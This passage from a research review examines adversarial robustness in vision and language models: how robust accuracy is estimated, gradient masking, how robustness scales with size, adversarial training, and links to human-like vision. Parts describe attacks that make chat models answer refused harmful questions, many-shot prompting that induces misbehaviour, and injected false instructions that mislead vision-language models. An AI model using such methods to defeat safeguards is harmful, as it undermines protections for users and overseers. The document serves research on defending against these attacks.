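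### Vision-language models from 2017 to 2026

Some newer studies cover models that can describe a scene or answer questions about it. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine such models from 2017 to 2025, ending with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. They used 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames that show complicated social situations. For each picture, 20 people wrote a description and another group voted for the best one, which became the standard. They scored each model by how close its descriptions were in meaning to the standard ones, using a language model's text vectors.

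On the film frames, the four older models did worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five newer ones came close to the highest-ranked. The newer models did about as well on 100 other pictures that had never been online, so their success didn't depend on having seen the film frames in training. Missed objects, misidentified objects, invented objects and failures to mention relevant objects had almost disappeared.

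The remaining difference was in which parts of the picture the descriptions depended on. Murlidaran and Eckstein covered about a third of each picture at a time and measured how much this changed people's and models' descriptions. They counted an error when a model's pattern of changes correlated much less with people's patterns than those patterns correlated with each other. Newer models made fewer of these errors on the film frames but about as many on the everyday photographs. Each correlation is based on only three masked regions, so individual cases are uncertain. The models also differ in much more than size, and the developers of the newer ones haven't published their designs, so the study shows progress over time but not how much of it came from scale.

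A model's errors can resemble people's in some respects but differ on individual questions. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave eight older models 851 questions about charts. GPT-4V, generally the best of them, tended to do well on the same three broad kinds of task as people. But on individual questions, all eight models' error patterns were only somewhat correlated with people's and were reliably distinct from them.

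Models from late 2026 make far fewer errors, but the tasks they find difficult still differ from the ones people find difficult. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on questions about pictures (84%). Eighteen models showed the opposite order, scoring 98% on mathematics and algorithms and 83% on pictures. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models. The percentages for people and models come from different sets of questions, all written to make models fail, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that only three solved. Nearly all the human errors were slips rather than faults in the questions, which may be one reason these errors did not predict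 where the models would fail.

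## Worst-case robustness: what happens under attack as models grow

The tests so far used difficult pictures, but none were computed to fool the particular model under test. When attackers compute such pictures, models that never trained on attacked pictures usually fail almost completely, whatever their size. Whether scale still has an effect depends partly on how researchers measure adversarial robustness.

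### How researchers estimate robust accuracy

To estimate robust accuracy, researchers usually run several attacks on each picture and count it as robust only if all of them fail. For $n$ pictures, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{rob}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\prod_{a}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta_{i,a}) = y_i\}$$

where $\delta_{i,a}$ is the change that attack $a$ produces for picture $i$. The product equals 1 only if the classifier gets every attacked version right. Adding another attack can lower the estimate but never raise it, which is why it is only an upper bound.

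Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 60 of 100 pictures and another fools it on 50. The estimate of worst-case robustness is the share of pictures on which both attacks fail. If the second attack succeeds only where the first does, the estimate is 40%. If it also succeeds on 20 pictures where the first failed, the estimate is 20%. Several different attacks therefore give a better estimate than several versions of the same one.

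The usual collection of attacks is AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes as an ensemble of four that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public ranking of models trained to resist attacks, uses it for every entry. Its fixed settings stop researchers from choosing a weak attack on their own model, even by accident. But AutoAttack doesn't adapt to any particular defence, so a custom attack may still lower a model's score.

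### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search missed adversarial images that exist nearby. A common cause of missed images is gradient masking, in which the model's gradient is not useful for finding them.

A simple case is a network that multiplies all its class scores by 1,000 before the softmax. The gradient of the loss $-\ln p_y$ with respect to the score of class $k$ is

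$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}\{k=y\}$$

Multiplying the scores by 1,000 turns a lead of 0.2 for the correct class into a lead of 200. The other probabilities fall to about $10^{-87}$, too small for a standard 32-bit number, so the computer stores them as zero and the whole gradient becomes zero. An attack that follows the gradient leaves the picture where it started. But multiplying the scores doesn't change which class scores highest, so every picture that fooled the network before still fools it. Measured robust accuracy might rise from near zero to almost the ordinary accuracy, even though true robust accuracy hasn't changed.

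Defences can mask gradients unintentionally, for example by rounding colours or altering the input at random. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in the title of a 2018 paper that such defences "give a false sense of security". One sign of masking is that a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, even though the white-box attacker knows more. Another is that accuracy stays high as the budget grows very large, even though an attacker with no limit could replace the whole picture.

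A badly designed attack can also make an undefended model look almost perfectly robust. Belousov and colleagues attacked the smallest DINOv2 model on a classification task where it normally scores 94.9%. Their strongest attack cut its accuracy to 0.39%. A variant that rounded the picture's colours at every step of the search cut it only to 91.6%, because the rounding spoiled the gradients.

### Undefended models of three sizes

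The same study's retrieval test is the cleanest comparison by size. Three DINOv2 models all scored below 1.6% mean average precision under attack with a budget of 3/255. A score of 100% means that every matching photograph ranks above every non-matching one.

| | 21 million parameters | 86 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.5 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
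| Version with momentum | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Version built to survive preprocessing | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.56 |

The three identical scores of 0.46% probably come from the measure and not from the models. Average precision can't reach zero, because even the worst possible ranking earns a little. If $R$ matching photographs come last in a collection of $N$, the $i$-th match is in place $N-R+i$, and the average precision is

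$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac{i}{N-R+i} \approx \frac{R+1}{2N}$$

With 45 matches among 5,000 photographs, the lowest possible score is 0.46%. The attack moves a picture's vector as far as possible from its original direction, so matching photographs should end up near the bottom of the ranking. If so, the score can't show any further damage at any of the three model sizes.

The score under the attack in the last row more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest. This difference could be real, but it doesn't make the largest model more robust in the worst case, because an attacker would use projected gradient descent instead.

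Size mattered more once Belousov and colleagues added their defence, which here reduces each colour channel to three levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, a technique known as dithering. Under the attack in the last row, retrieval rose to 72.0%, 82.8% and 88.9% for the three sizes, so the largest model did as well as it had on untouched pictures. One reason is that larger models cope better with dithered pictures. Without any attack, dithering lowered retrieval by 7.3 points for the smallest model and only 0.3 for the largest. Robustness to a synthetic shift can therefore reduce the performance lost by using a defence against attacks.

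The 88.9% probably overestimates worst-case robustness. The attack on the two larger models did not account for the dithering. When Belousov and colleagues attacked the smallest model with a method that did, the model's score fell from 72.0% to 67.6%. Rounding also interferes with gradients, so a better attack might lower all of these scores further.

They also attacked PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell from 95.9% to 71.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 72.7% to 32.4% on questions with a number as the answer. The remaining accuracy doesn't show that a bigger model resists attacks better, because the attack only disturbed the output of PaliGemma's image network, without aiming at a wrong answer, and guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right.

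### The floor effect

When every model scores close to zero, a test can't tell which one is more robust. Let $m(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes a classifier get picture $x$ wrong, with $m(x)=0$ if it is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big(m(x) > \varepsilon\big)$$

Here is an invented example. A small model needs an average change of 0.25/255 before it fails, and a large one needs twice as much, 0.5/255. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that both models get every untouched picture right and that $m(x)$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $\bar m$, so robust accuracy is $e^{-\varepsilon/\bar m}$:

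| Budget | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 37% | 61% |
| 1/255 | 1.8% | 13.5% |
| 4/255 | 0.00001% | 0.03% |

The large model is twice as robust, and it leads by 24 points at the smallest budget. At 4/255, a standard budget for ImageNet, both models appear to have no robustness. To reach 50% at that budget, a model would need an average margin of 5.8/255, about 23 times that of the small model.

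The scores at standard budgets can therefore fairly be called flat, but the distance to the nearest adversarial picture may have changed. The DINOv2 results imply that this distance stayed well below 3/255 for most pictures, even after a fourteenfold increase in parameters. Belousov and colleagues used only one budget, so their results can't show whether the distance grew by half, doubled or stayed the same. Finding out would require measuring $m(x)$ directly, or testing models of several sizes at budgets small enough for some of them to withstand the attack.

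Such a difference might have little practical importance. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so a change smaller than 1/255 disappears when someone saves the picture. A model that resists changes of 0.5/255 and one that resists 0.25/255 are about equally easy to fool with a saved file. The difference would matter more for a theory of why adversarial examples exist, since a distance that grows slowly with model size needs a different explanation from one that doesn't grow at all.

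Testing several attack budgets doesn't isolate the effect of size if the models also differ in other ways. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5, which has 13 billion parameters, and a smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. The Llama model was less accurate on untouched pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly at the larger budgets. The two models have different designs and training data, so the difference may be unrelated to size. A model that starts with fewer correct answers also has fewer to lose, so a smaller drop is weak evidence of greater robustness.

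### Attacks built on other models

Scores also stay away from zero when the attacks are weaker. Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, tested 13 vision-language models on 832 questions about physical scenes, such as what a car will do next or whether a robot has finished its task. Some of their 12 attack methods changed the pixels slightly, while others edited the picture or added misleading text. The attackers had no access to the target models. They prepared each attack in advance, using other models where necessary, and submitted it once.

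In the Qwen3.5 family, average attack success fell from 47.4% for the model with 9 billion parameters to 45.4% for the one with 122 billion. This looks like a small gain in robustness, but the measure appears to count any wrong answer to an attacked question, including answers that were wrong before the attack. Lou and colleagues compare attack success directly with the error rate on untouched questions, and for one weak attack the two are nearly equal. Subtracting the ordinary errors removes the gain:

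| Qwen3.5 model | Errors without attack | Errors under attack | Added by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 31.1% | 47.4% | 16.3 points |
| 27 billion | 28.8% | 45.2% | 16.4 points |
| 122 billion | 27.2% | 45.4% | 18.2 points |

The largest model made fewer errors under attack because it made fewer errors without attack. The attacks raised its error rate at least as much as the smallest model's. The older Qwen3-VL family shows the same pattern. As model size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters, the error rate fell by 5.0 points without attack and by 4.0 points under attack.

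These differences are small enough that chance could explain them. The 122-billion-parameter model also uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time, so its computation per word is close to that of the smallest model. But the results give no sign that size reduces the damage from an attack. The most effective method, which adds false instructions to the question without changing the picture, succeeded 63.7% of the time on the smallest Qwen3.5 model and 64.3% on the largest.

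The success of transferred image attacks also depends on how closely the target resembles the models the attackers used to build them, so a model can do well merely because its image network is unusual. Size alone doesn't seem to protect against these attacks. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested two large models on 200 pictures that other researchers had altered to fool different systems. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 63.5% on the original pictures and 27.0% on the altered ones. Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion, fell from 57.0% to 13.0%.

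### A steep trend with masks and colour changes

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report a much larger benefit from size in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often an attack caused an error on an image the model had originally classified correctly, and fitted a line to the results. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a drop of 13.4 percentage points in attack success, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of 3.2 points.

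Large models usually have large training sets, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both quantities together:

$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 137.67 - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{pictures})$$

By this formula, doubling the number of parameters lowers attack success by 3.8 points, while doubling the data lowers it by only 0.14. This separation of the two effects is not very reliable, because the models also differ in design, training method and image resolution.

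The term "attack" has an unusually broad meaning here. The six categories are random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of semi-transparent geometric mask, altered objects, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and the paintings and other renditions of ImageNet-R. None of them uses the model's gradients, and there is no limit on the size of the change. For the most part, every model receives the same kinds of alteration, regardless of its weaknesses. In the notation used above, attack success is

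$$\Pr\big(f(A(x)) \neq y \;\big|\; f(x) = y\big)$$

for a fixed alteration $A$, with no maximum over possible changes. This is an error rate under synthetic and natural shifts, which is already known to improve with size.

The DINOv2 models show how much this choice matters. The largest, with 1.1 billion parameters, had the lowest attack success rate of all 36 models, at 10.3%, and the 300-million-parameter version was close behind. But that same 300-million-parameter version scored only 0.46% on retrieval when Belousov and colleagues attacked it with gradients.

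Zimmerli and colleagues leave testing whether their trend holds under gradient-based attacks to future work. Their results are still relevant to deliberate misuse, since someone trying to get a picture past an automatic filter might just lay a pattern over it. With one of the heavier patterns, the best of five models was about 87% accurate, while six people stayed above 93%. Larger models would probably do better against this kind of evasion, as long as the person doesn't search for a pattern that defeats the specific model.

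### Language models

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked language models by adding a short string of characters to their input. They used Pythia, an open family of models, at sizes from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on six two-label classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. Attack success is the share of correctly labelled texts that the attack caused the model to mislabel. They set the attack strength separately for each task so that success would not stay at 0% or 100%, which largely avoids the floor effect.

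Larger models were often but not always more robust. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, attack success fell from almost 100% against the smallest model to under 20% against the largest. On spam classification, attacks succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a task of comparing the lengths of two words. In Qwen2.5, a newer family tested from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, size seemed to help on two of four classification tasks.

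Part of the robustness gain on IMDB may come from larger models being better at classifying reviews in general. The smallest Pythia model classified 86% of the unaltered reviews correctly, and the largest about 96%. The attack success rate excludes reviews that a model misclassified before the attack, but a weak model probably classifies many of the others correctly by only a small margin, and those would be easy to flip.

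The trend was steadier on a seventh task, in which an attacker tries to make Qwen2.5 answer a harmful question that it would normally refuse. Each increase in model size improved resistance to the attack. Howe and colleagues attribute this trend to safety training, which the Qwen2.5 models had received and the models in the classification tasks had not.

They also measured how much effort an attack requires, a finer measure than whether it succeeds. At every size, the attack success rate rose smoothly as the attacker searched for longer. Larger Pythia models required more search steps than smaller ones to reach the same success rate, while Qwen2.5 models required about the same number at all sizes. Attacking a larger model always takes more compute in total because each step involves running the model, but this added compute does not make the model's answers more stable.

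Other work on language models is equally mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews several results on attempts to make chat models misbehave. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack successfully as they grew, while models without that training showed no trend. Another study found no correlation between size and robustness to attack within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. A third found that when a long prompt contained many examples of bad behaviour, larger models misbehaved after fewer examples. Larger models are better at learning from examples in a prompt, which in this case helps the attacker.

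### Models trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training has a much larger effect than any of the increases in size above. Bunzel lists 30 ImageNet models that trained on attacked pictures, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255 ranges from about 26% to 62.1%, with an average of 46.7%. The best model is a version of Swin-L with roughly 200 million parameters, which makes it smaller than the largest DINOv2 model that Belousov and colleagues tested. But on untouched pictures, the 30 models score on average 8.5 points lower than ordinary models of the same design.

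Vision-language models show a similar contrast. McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5 under attack on four captioning and question-answering benchmarks. The ordinary version averaged 1.0, a version whose image network had some additional training on attacked pictures averaged 20.1, and a version with adversarial training both during and after pretraining averaged 61.5.

Size also helps more clearly once models train against attacks. Howe and colleagues trained their Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers adversarially over repeated rounds. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and with enough rounds it fell below 5% at every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example takes more to process. They were also more resistant when the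 attacker put the attack string near the end of the text instead of at the very end. When the string came at the beginning, none of the models kept much of its resistance.

Canale reanalysed the Pythia data to see how the cost of this defence grows with size. For eight models from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, he calculated the computation required to bring attack success on the spam task down to 10% while keeping ordinary accuracy within two points of where it began. The best fit was

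$$\text{defence compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defence compute. Pythia models all learned from the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to $N$. The defence fell from about 0.3% of that compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

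The true exponent could be higher. Howe and colleagues gave small models more rounds of training, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, and Canale notes that this probably overstated how much training small models need. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be informative. The result also depends on the attack used in training. Models trained against random strings did not reach the 10% target against the stronger attack at any size.

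Howe and colleagues found that attackers had the advantage at every model size they studied, though it shrank as models grew. They calculated how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender uses more. Doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. They suggest that defenders could gain the advantage if the trend continues, but this extrapolates from fairly small models and one defence.

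### More computation at answering time

A model can also use more computation on each answer, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that this made OpenAI's reasoning models more robust, with the success rate of many text attacks falling towards zero. According to McDonald and colleagues, it helped much less against altered pictures. Attacks on o1, an early reasoning model, succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of computation shown.

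McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning only helps if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input. They tested this by asking models to reason before classifying the 200 altered pictures mentioned above:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, some adversarial training | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, extensive adversarial training | 62.0% | 73.0% |
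| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The LLaVA models chose among 30 labels and the two large models among 1,000, so only the gains are comparable. Only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly by the study's standard, a p-value below 0.01. That strict threshold exaggerates the difference between them and the other models, since ordinary LLaVA-1.5 gained 6.5 points (p = 0.042) and Qwen2.5-VL gained 5 points (p = 0.013). With more pictures, both gains might have counted as significant.

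The better evidence comes from experiments that change only the adversarial training. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, gained little accuracy on attacked pictures from thousands of additional words of reasoning about each one. After McDonald and colleagues trained its image network on attacked pictures, the same amount of reasoning raised its accuracy significantly.

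## Whether human-like vision and adversarial robustness go together

Making models see more as people do might help them resist attacks without the drawbacks of adversarial training. People can hardly see most adversarial perturbations, and they still recognise a perturbed picture of a bus as a bus. If human-like vision does help, more human-like models should be harder to fool, and models trained to resist attacks should classify pictures more as people do.

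Comparing models with people is a little unfair to the models, because attackers can compute perturbations from a network's own gradients but can't do the same with a person's visual system. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that biological visual systems may also have adversarial weaknesses, which would be hard to find by experiment. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues made pictures that fooled both networks and people who had little time to look. Still, ordinary human vision copes easily with perturbations that reduce undefended networks to almost zero accuracy.

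### The robustness of human-like models

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared human-likeness and robustness across 118 image models, using 106 benchmarks from the Brain-Score ranking. Neural benchmarks compare a model's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, and behavioural ones compare its answers with people's. Engineering benchmarks mostly measure accuracy on distorted or unfamiliar pictures. To measure robustness, they ran AutoAttack with budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, well below the usual 4/255, so that the models' scores would differ instead of all falling to zero.

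Average scores predicted robustness poorly. The neural average accounted for at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy. The behavioural average accounted for 7%, and only at the smallest budget. The engineering average accounted for up to 27% at the two smaller budgets but had no significant relation to robustness at the largest.

The correlations for individual benchmarks varied much more. Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the two larger budgets, so models that behaved more like people on them tended to be easier to fool. The strongest positive correlations came from benchmarks that involve texture or shape. These included several scores from the cue-conflict test, where a higher score means more use of shape, and two measures of how well a model predicts the visual cortex's response to texture-like pictures.

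Ordinary accuracy probably explains part of this pattern, because robust accuracy can't exceed it and the 118 models range from AlexNet to large CLIP models. At a budget of 0.25/255, a better classifier starts with more correct answers and may keep some of them under attack. At 1/255, most undefended models probably have few correct answers left, so the differences in robustness would mainly reflect which models were trained on attacked pictures.

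Several of the 118 models, including versions of ResNet-50, were trained on adversarial images. Adversarial training raises both shape bias and robustness, so even a few such models can produce a correlation between the two. For example, suppose that 110 undefended models all have a robust accuracy of zero, with cue-conflict scores that average 20% and have a standard deviation of 10 points, while eight adversarially trained models each have a robust accuracy of 50% and a cue-conflict score of 44%. The correlation across all 118 models would be 0.53, even though undefended models with higher cue-conflict scores are no more robust than those with lower scores.

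If the real models resemble this example, a larger dataset or network could raise a model's shape bias without making it harder to fool. The relevant correlations for shape bias gained through scale are those for undefended models alone, which Hoak and colleagues don't report.

Copying parts of the visual system may also protect networks less than it first seemed to. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues reported that networks became more robust when their first layers simulated V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Hoak and colleagues had to drop all seven such networks from their study because AutoAttack could not run on them, which they attributed to altered or masked gradients. They suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated the networks' robustness.

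### Robust classifiers on controversial pictures

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarially trained classifiers categorize pictures as people do. They used controversial stimuli, which are pictures designed to make two models disagree. Even if the two models respond similarly to ordinary photographs, at least one of them must disagree with a person who chooses between their answers to a controversial stimulus.

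To make such a picture, they picked two robust classifiers, $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$, and two classes, such as lion ($A$) and race car ($B$). They then searched for a picture $x$ that minimises

$$-\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x)$$

This sum is close to zero only if the first classifier gives "lion" a probability close to one and the second does the same for "race car". The search adjusted the 130 numbers that control an image generator, rather than the pixels. The resulting pictures contained object-like forms, whereas in earlier work by Golan and colleagues, pictures made by adjusting pixels until two robust models disagreed were often unrecognisable to people. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect it.

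The four classifiers were all trained against attacks with a budget of 4/255, and their robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42% to 62%. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 pictures and showed each one to ten of the 60 participants, who chose between the two disputed classes.

Each classifier matched between 48.6% and 51.3% of people's choices on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority vote of the other nine viewers matched between 85.0% and 86.8% of each viewer's choices, so people largely agreed about what the pictures showed. Even where all ten viewers agreed, the classifiers matched them only 45% to 55% of the time.

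The design fixes the average score at 50%, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and every human choice agrees with one of them. Individual classifiers could still score higher or lower. According to a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that matched people's judgements would have scored about 86%, and the other three would then have averaged about 38%. But none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest.

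Because the search looked for disagreements, the results don't measure how often robust classifiers and people disagree about ordinary photographs. On pictures designed to make other classifiers disagree, which are a fairer test, the four classifiers matched between 64.6% and 72.0% of people's choices. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make any of the pictures, matched 67.3% on average, while two people who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. This comparison is still somewhat biased against the 17, because they may share weaknesses with the robust classifiers used to make the pictures.

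Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, ordinary accuracy or robust accuracy. However, the study could only have detected a strong relation, because the sample was small and all the models rank highly for robustness.

Reznik and colleagues did not test undefended models on these pictures, so their results can't show whether adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to people. Golan and colleagues' earlier work suggests that it does. They designed small pictures so that undefended and adversarially trained models would classify them differently, and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained models.

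### Adversarial training on altered pictures

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested adversarially trained networks on the 17 sets of altered pictures that Geirhos and colleagues showed to people in 2021. These are the percentages of correct answers for two versions of ResNet-50, one of them trained against attacks with a budget of 4/255.

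| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict | 17.4 | 43.1 | 77.6 |
| Silhouettes | 48.1 | 58.8 | 75.3 |
| Rotated | 73.9 | 64.1 | 84.5 |
| Noisy | 38.0 | 26.3 | 55.4 |
| Changed contrast | 83.6 | 29.3 | 66.1 |

Adversarial training made the network name the shape in cue-conflict pictures more than twice as often and raised its error consistency with people from 0.18 to 0.25. Both changes made the network more human-like. Its average accuracy over the 17 sets hardly changed (from 54.5% to 53.1%), but it became less accurate on rotated and noisy pictures, where it had already been worse than people. It also lost more than half of its accuracy on pictures with changed contrast, where it had been better than people.

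A vision transformer with about the same number of parameters lost more accuracy. Its average over the 17 sets fell from 68.9% to 60.6%, and its accuracy on pictures that kept only fine detail fell from 69.8% to 37.0%. Larger networks did better on many of the sets, but their errors were not consistently more human-like. Three adversarially trained transformers with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters had error consistencies of 0.241, 0.248 and 0.227.

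Gavrikov and colleagues looked for an explanation in how coarse or fine the patterns in each kind of picture are, which other researchers have proposed as a common cause of shape bias and adversarial robustness.

### Low spatial frequencies as a common cause

A Fourier transform breaks a picture into striped patterns. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Low frequencies carry broad forms, and high frequencies carry fine detail such as fur. People see little of the faintest fine detail, but an undefended network can use it, and so can an attacker. A network that relied on low frequencies might depend more on shape and be harder to fool.

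Blurring is a simple way to remove high frequencies. On a picture $w$ pixels wide, a Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies the strength of a pattern with $k$ cycles by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2(k/w)^2}$$

On a 224-pixel picture, the 2.5-pixel blur from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* leaves 0.01% of a pattern with 60 cycles across the picture, but 78% of a pattern with 10. An attacker who knows about the blur can therefore search among coarse patterns instead of fine ones. Blurring makes a network harder to fool only to the extent that coarse perturbations have to be larger to work.

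In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) trained a network on small grey pictures while also encouraging it to treat two pictures as similar if they produced similar activity in the visual cortex of mice. This encouragement increased the average size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255. With recordings from monkeys and a different network, the smallest perturbation grew from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255.

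They then combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another and had the networks classify the result. The mouse-guided network relied on lower frequencies than the same network without mouse data. Among other robust models, most of them adversarially trained, those that required larger perturbations to cause errors also tended to have more low-frequency content in those perturbations. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that units inside robust networks prefer frequencies closer to those preferred by neurons in monkey V1.

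Li and colleagues ran strong gradient-based attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each picture. However, each attack had to produce a specific wrong answer, chosen at random beforehand. An attacker who accepts any wrong answer can usually succeed with a smaller perturbation, so the averages probably overstate the networks' robustness. Even an average of 3.09/255 is far below 8/255, the usual perturbation limit for pictures of this kind. At that limit, the mouse-guided network would probably also score near zero.

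The explanation fitted ImageNet less well. Two adversarially trained models relied on lower frequencies than an ordinary network but did worse on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features of larger images may not be low-frequency.

### Which frequencies people and networks use

People don't rely mainly on the lowest frequencies either. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to pictures in one narrow band of frequencies at a time and measured how much it took to lower accuracy to 50%. Noise lowered the accuracy of the 14 people tested almost only when it was in a middle band, from about 28 to 56 cycles per picture. This band is one octave wide, meaning its highest frequency is twice its lowest. The bands in which noise lowered the accuracy of 76 networks were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide.

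Networks with narrower bands, closer to the human band, had a higher shape bias. But among adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones had wider bands. These opposite trends are hard to reconcile with a single common cause of shape bias and robustness.

Subramanian and colleagues tested robustness only roughly, using just projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 0.1 (about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). Most of the undefended networks scored near the bottom of the scale, so the test could hardly detect differences among them.

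Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the common cause by experiment. They started with small networks trained to imitate activity in different areas of the human visual cortex. Networks that imitated later areas were more robust and relied more on the human band. Across these networks and several controls, robustness and reliance on the human band had a rank correlation of 0.98. Robustness had a correlation of 0.87 with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per picture.

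They then trained new networks to rely on chosen frequencies, without using any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they randomly shifted the striped patterns outside the chosen band, which destroyed the shapes those patterns formed. The networks learned to rely more on the chosen band, but relying on the human band made them easier to fool, and stronger training of this kind increased the effect. Combining the human band with the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness.

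Relying on low frequencies alone improved robustness modestly at most, even though it changed the networks' use of frequencies much more than learning from brain activity did. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning from brain activity, and that the robustness comes mainly from something else. They tested robustness only with projected gradient descent, using perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. A stronger attack might shrink the gains from low frequencies or brain data, but it couldn't improve the results of the networks that relied on the human band, which had already done worse under the weaker attack.

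### Training on what a growing child sees

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report larger gains from a different kind of training. They altered the training pictures using measurements of human sight from birth to age 25. The pictures start out blurred and almost grey, with their weaker patterns removed, and gradually become normal. For a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million pictures, this raised shape bias from 34% to 83% and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

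Surprisingly, blur alone raised shape bias to only 41%, while removing weak patterns raised it to 73%. Removing weak patterns also removes much of the fine detail, because fine patterns in natural pictures are usually weak, but it keeps strong fine patterns. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applied similar limits to video and also found greater robustness to corruptions.

Under projected gradient descent, the network's accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. The budget was 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, which is too small a change to survive in an ordinary image file. Lu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. If the smallest successful perturbations follow the exponential distribution used earlier to illustrate the floor effect, a network that gets 60% of unaltered images right and 39% at this budget would get less than 0.1% right at the usual budget of 4/255. This illustrates how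 a network can gain accuracy at a tiny budget and still have almost no robustness at a standard one, though the true figure could be higher or lower.

Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to "black-box attacks", but these were three kinds of random noise, so the results concern synthetic shifts. The networks they trained adversarially for comparison withstood the gradient attacks well but were less accurate on the random noise than the networks trained on the developmental pictures, which took less than a quarter of the time to train.

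## Why average error can fall while adversarial examples remain close

Undefended networks tolerate a lot of random noise but very little adversarial change, as the first attacks on handwritten digits showed. Simple geometry explains much of this difference, and also why a large fall in average error may hardly increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

### A flat boundary in many dimensions

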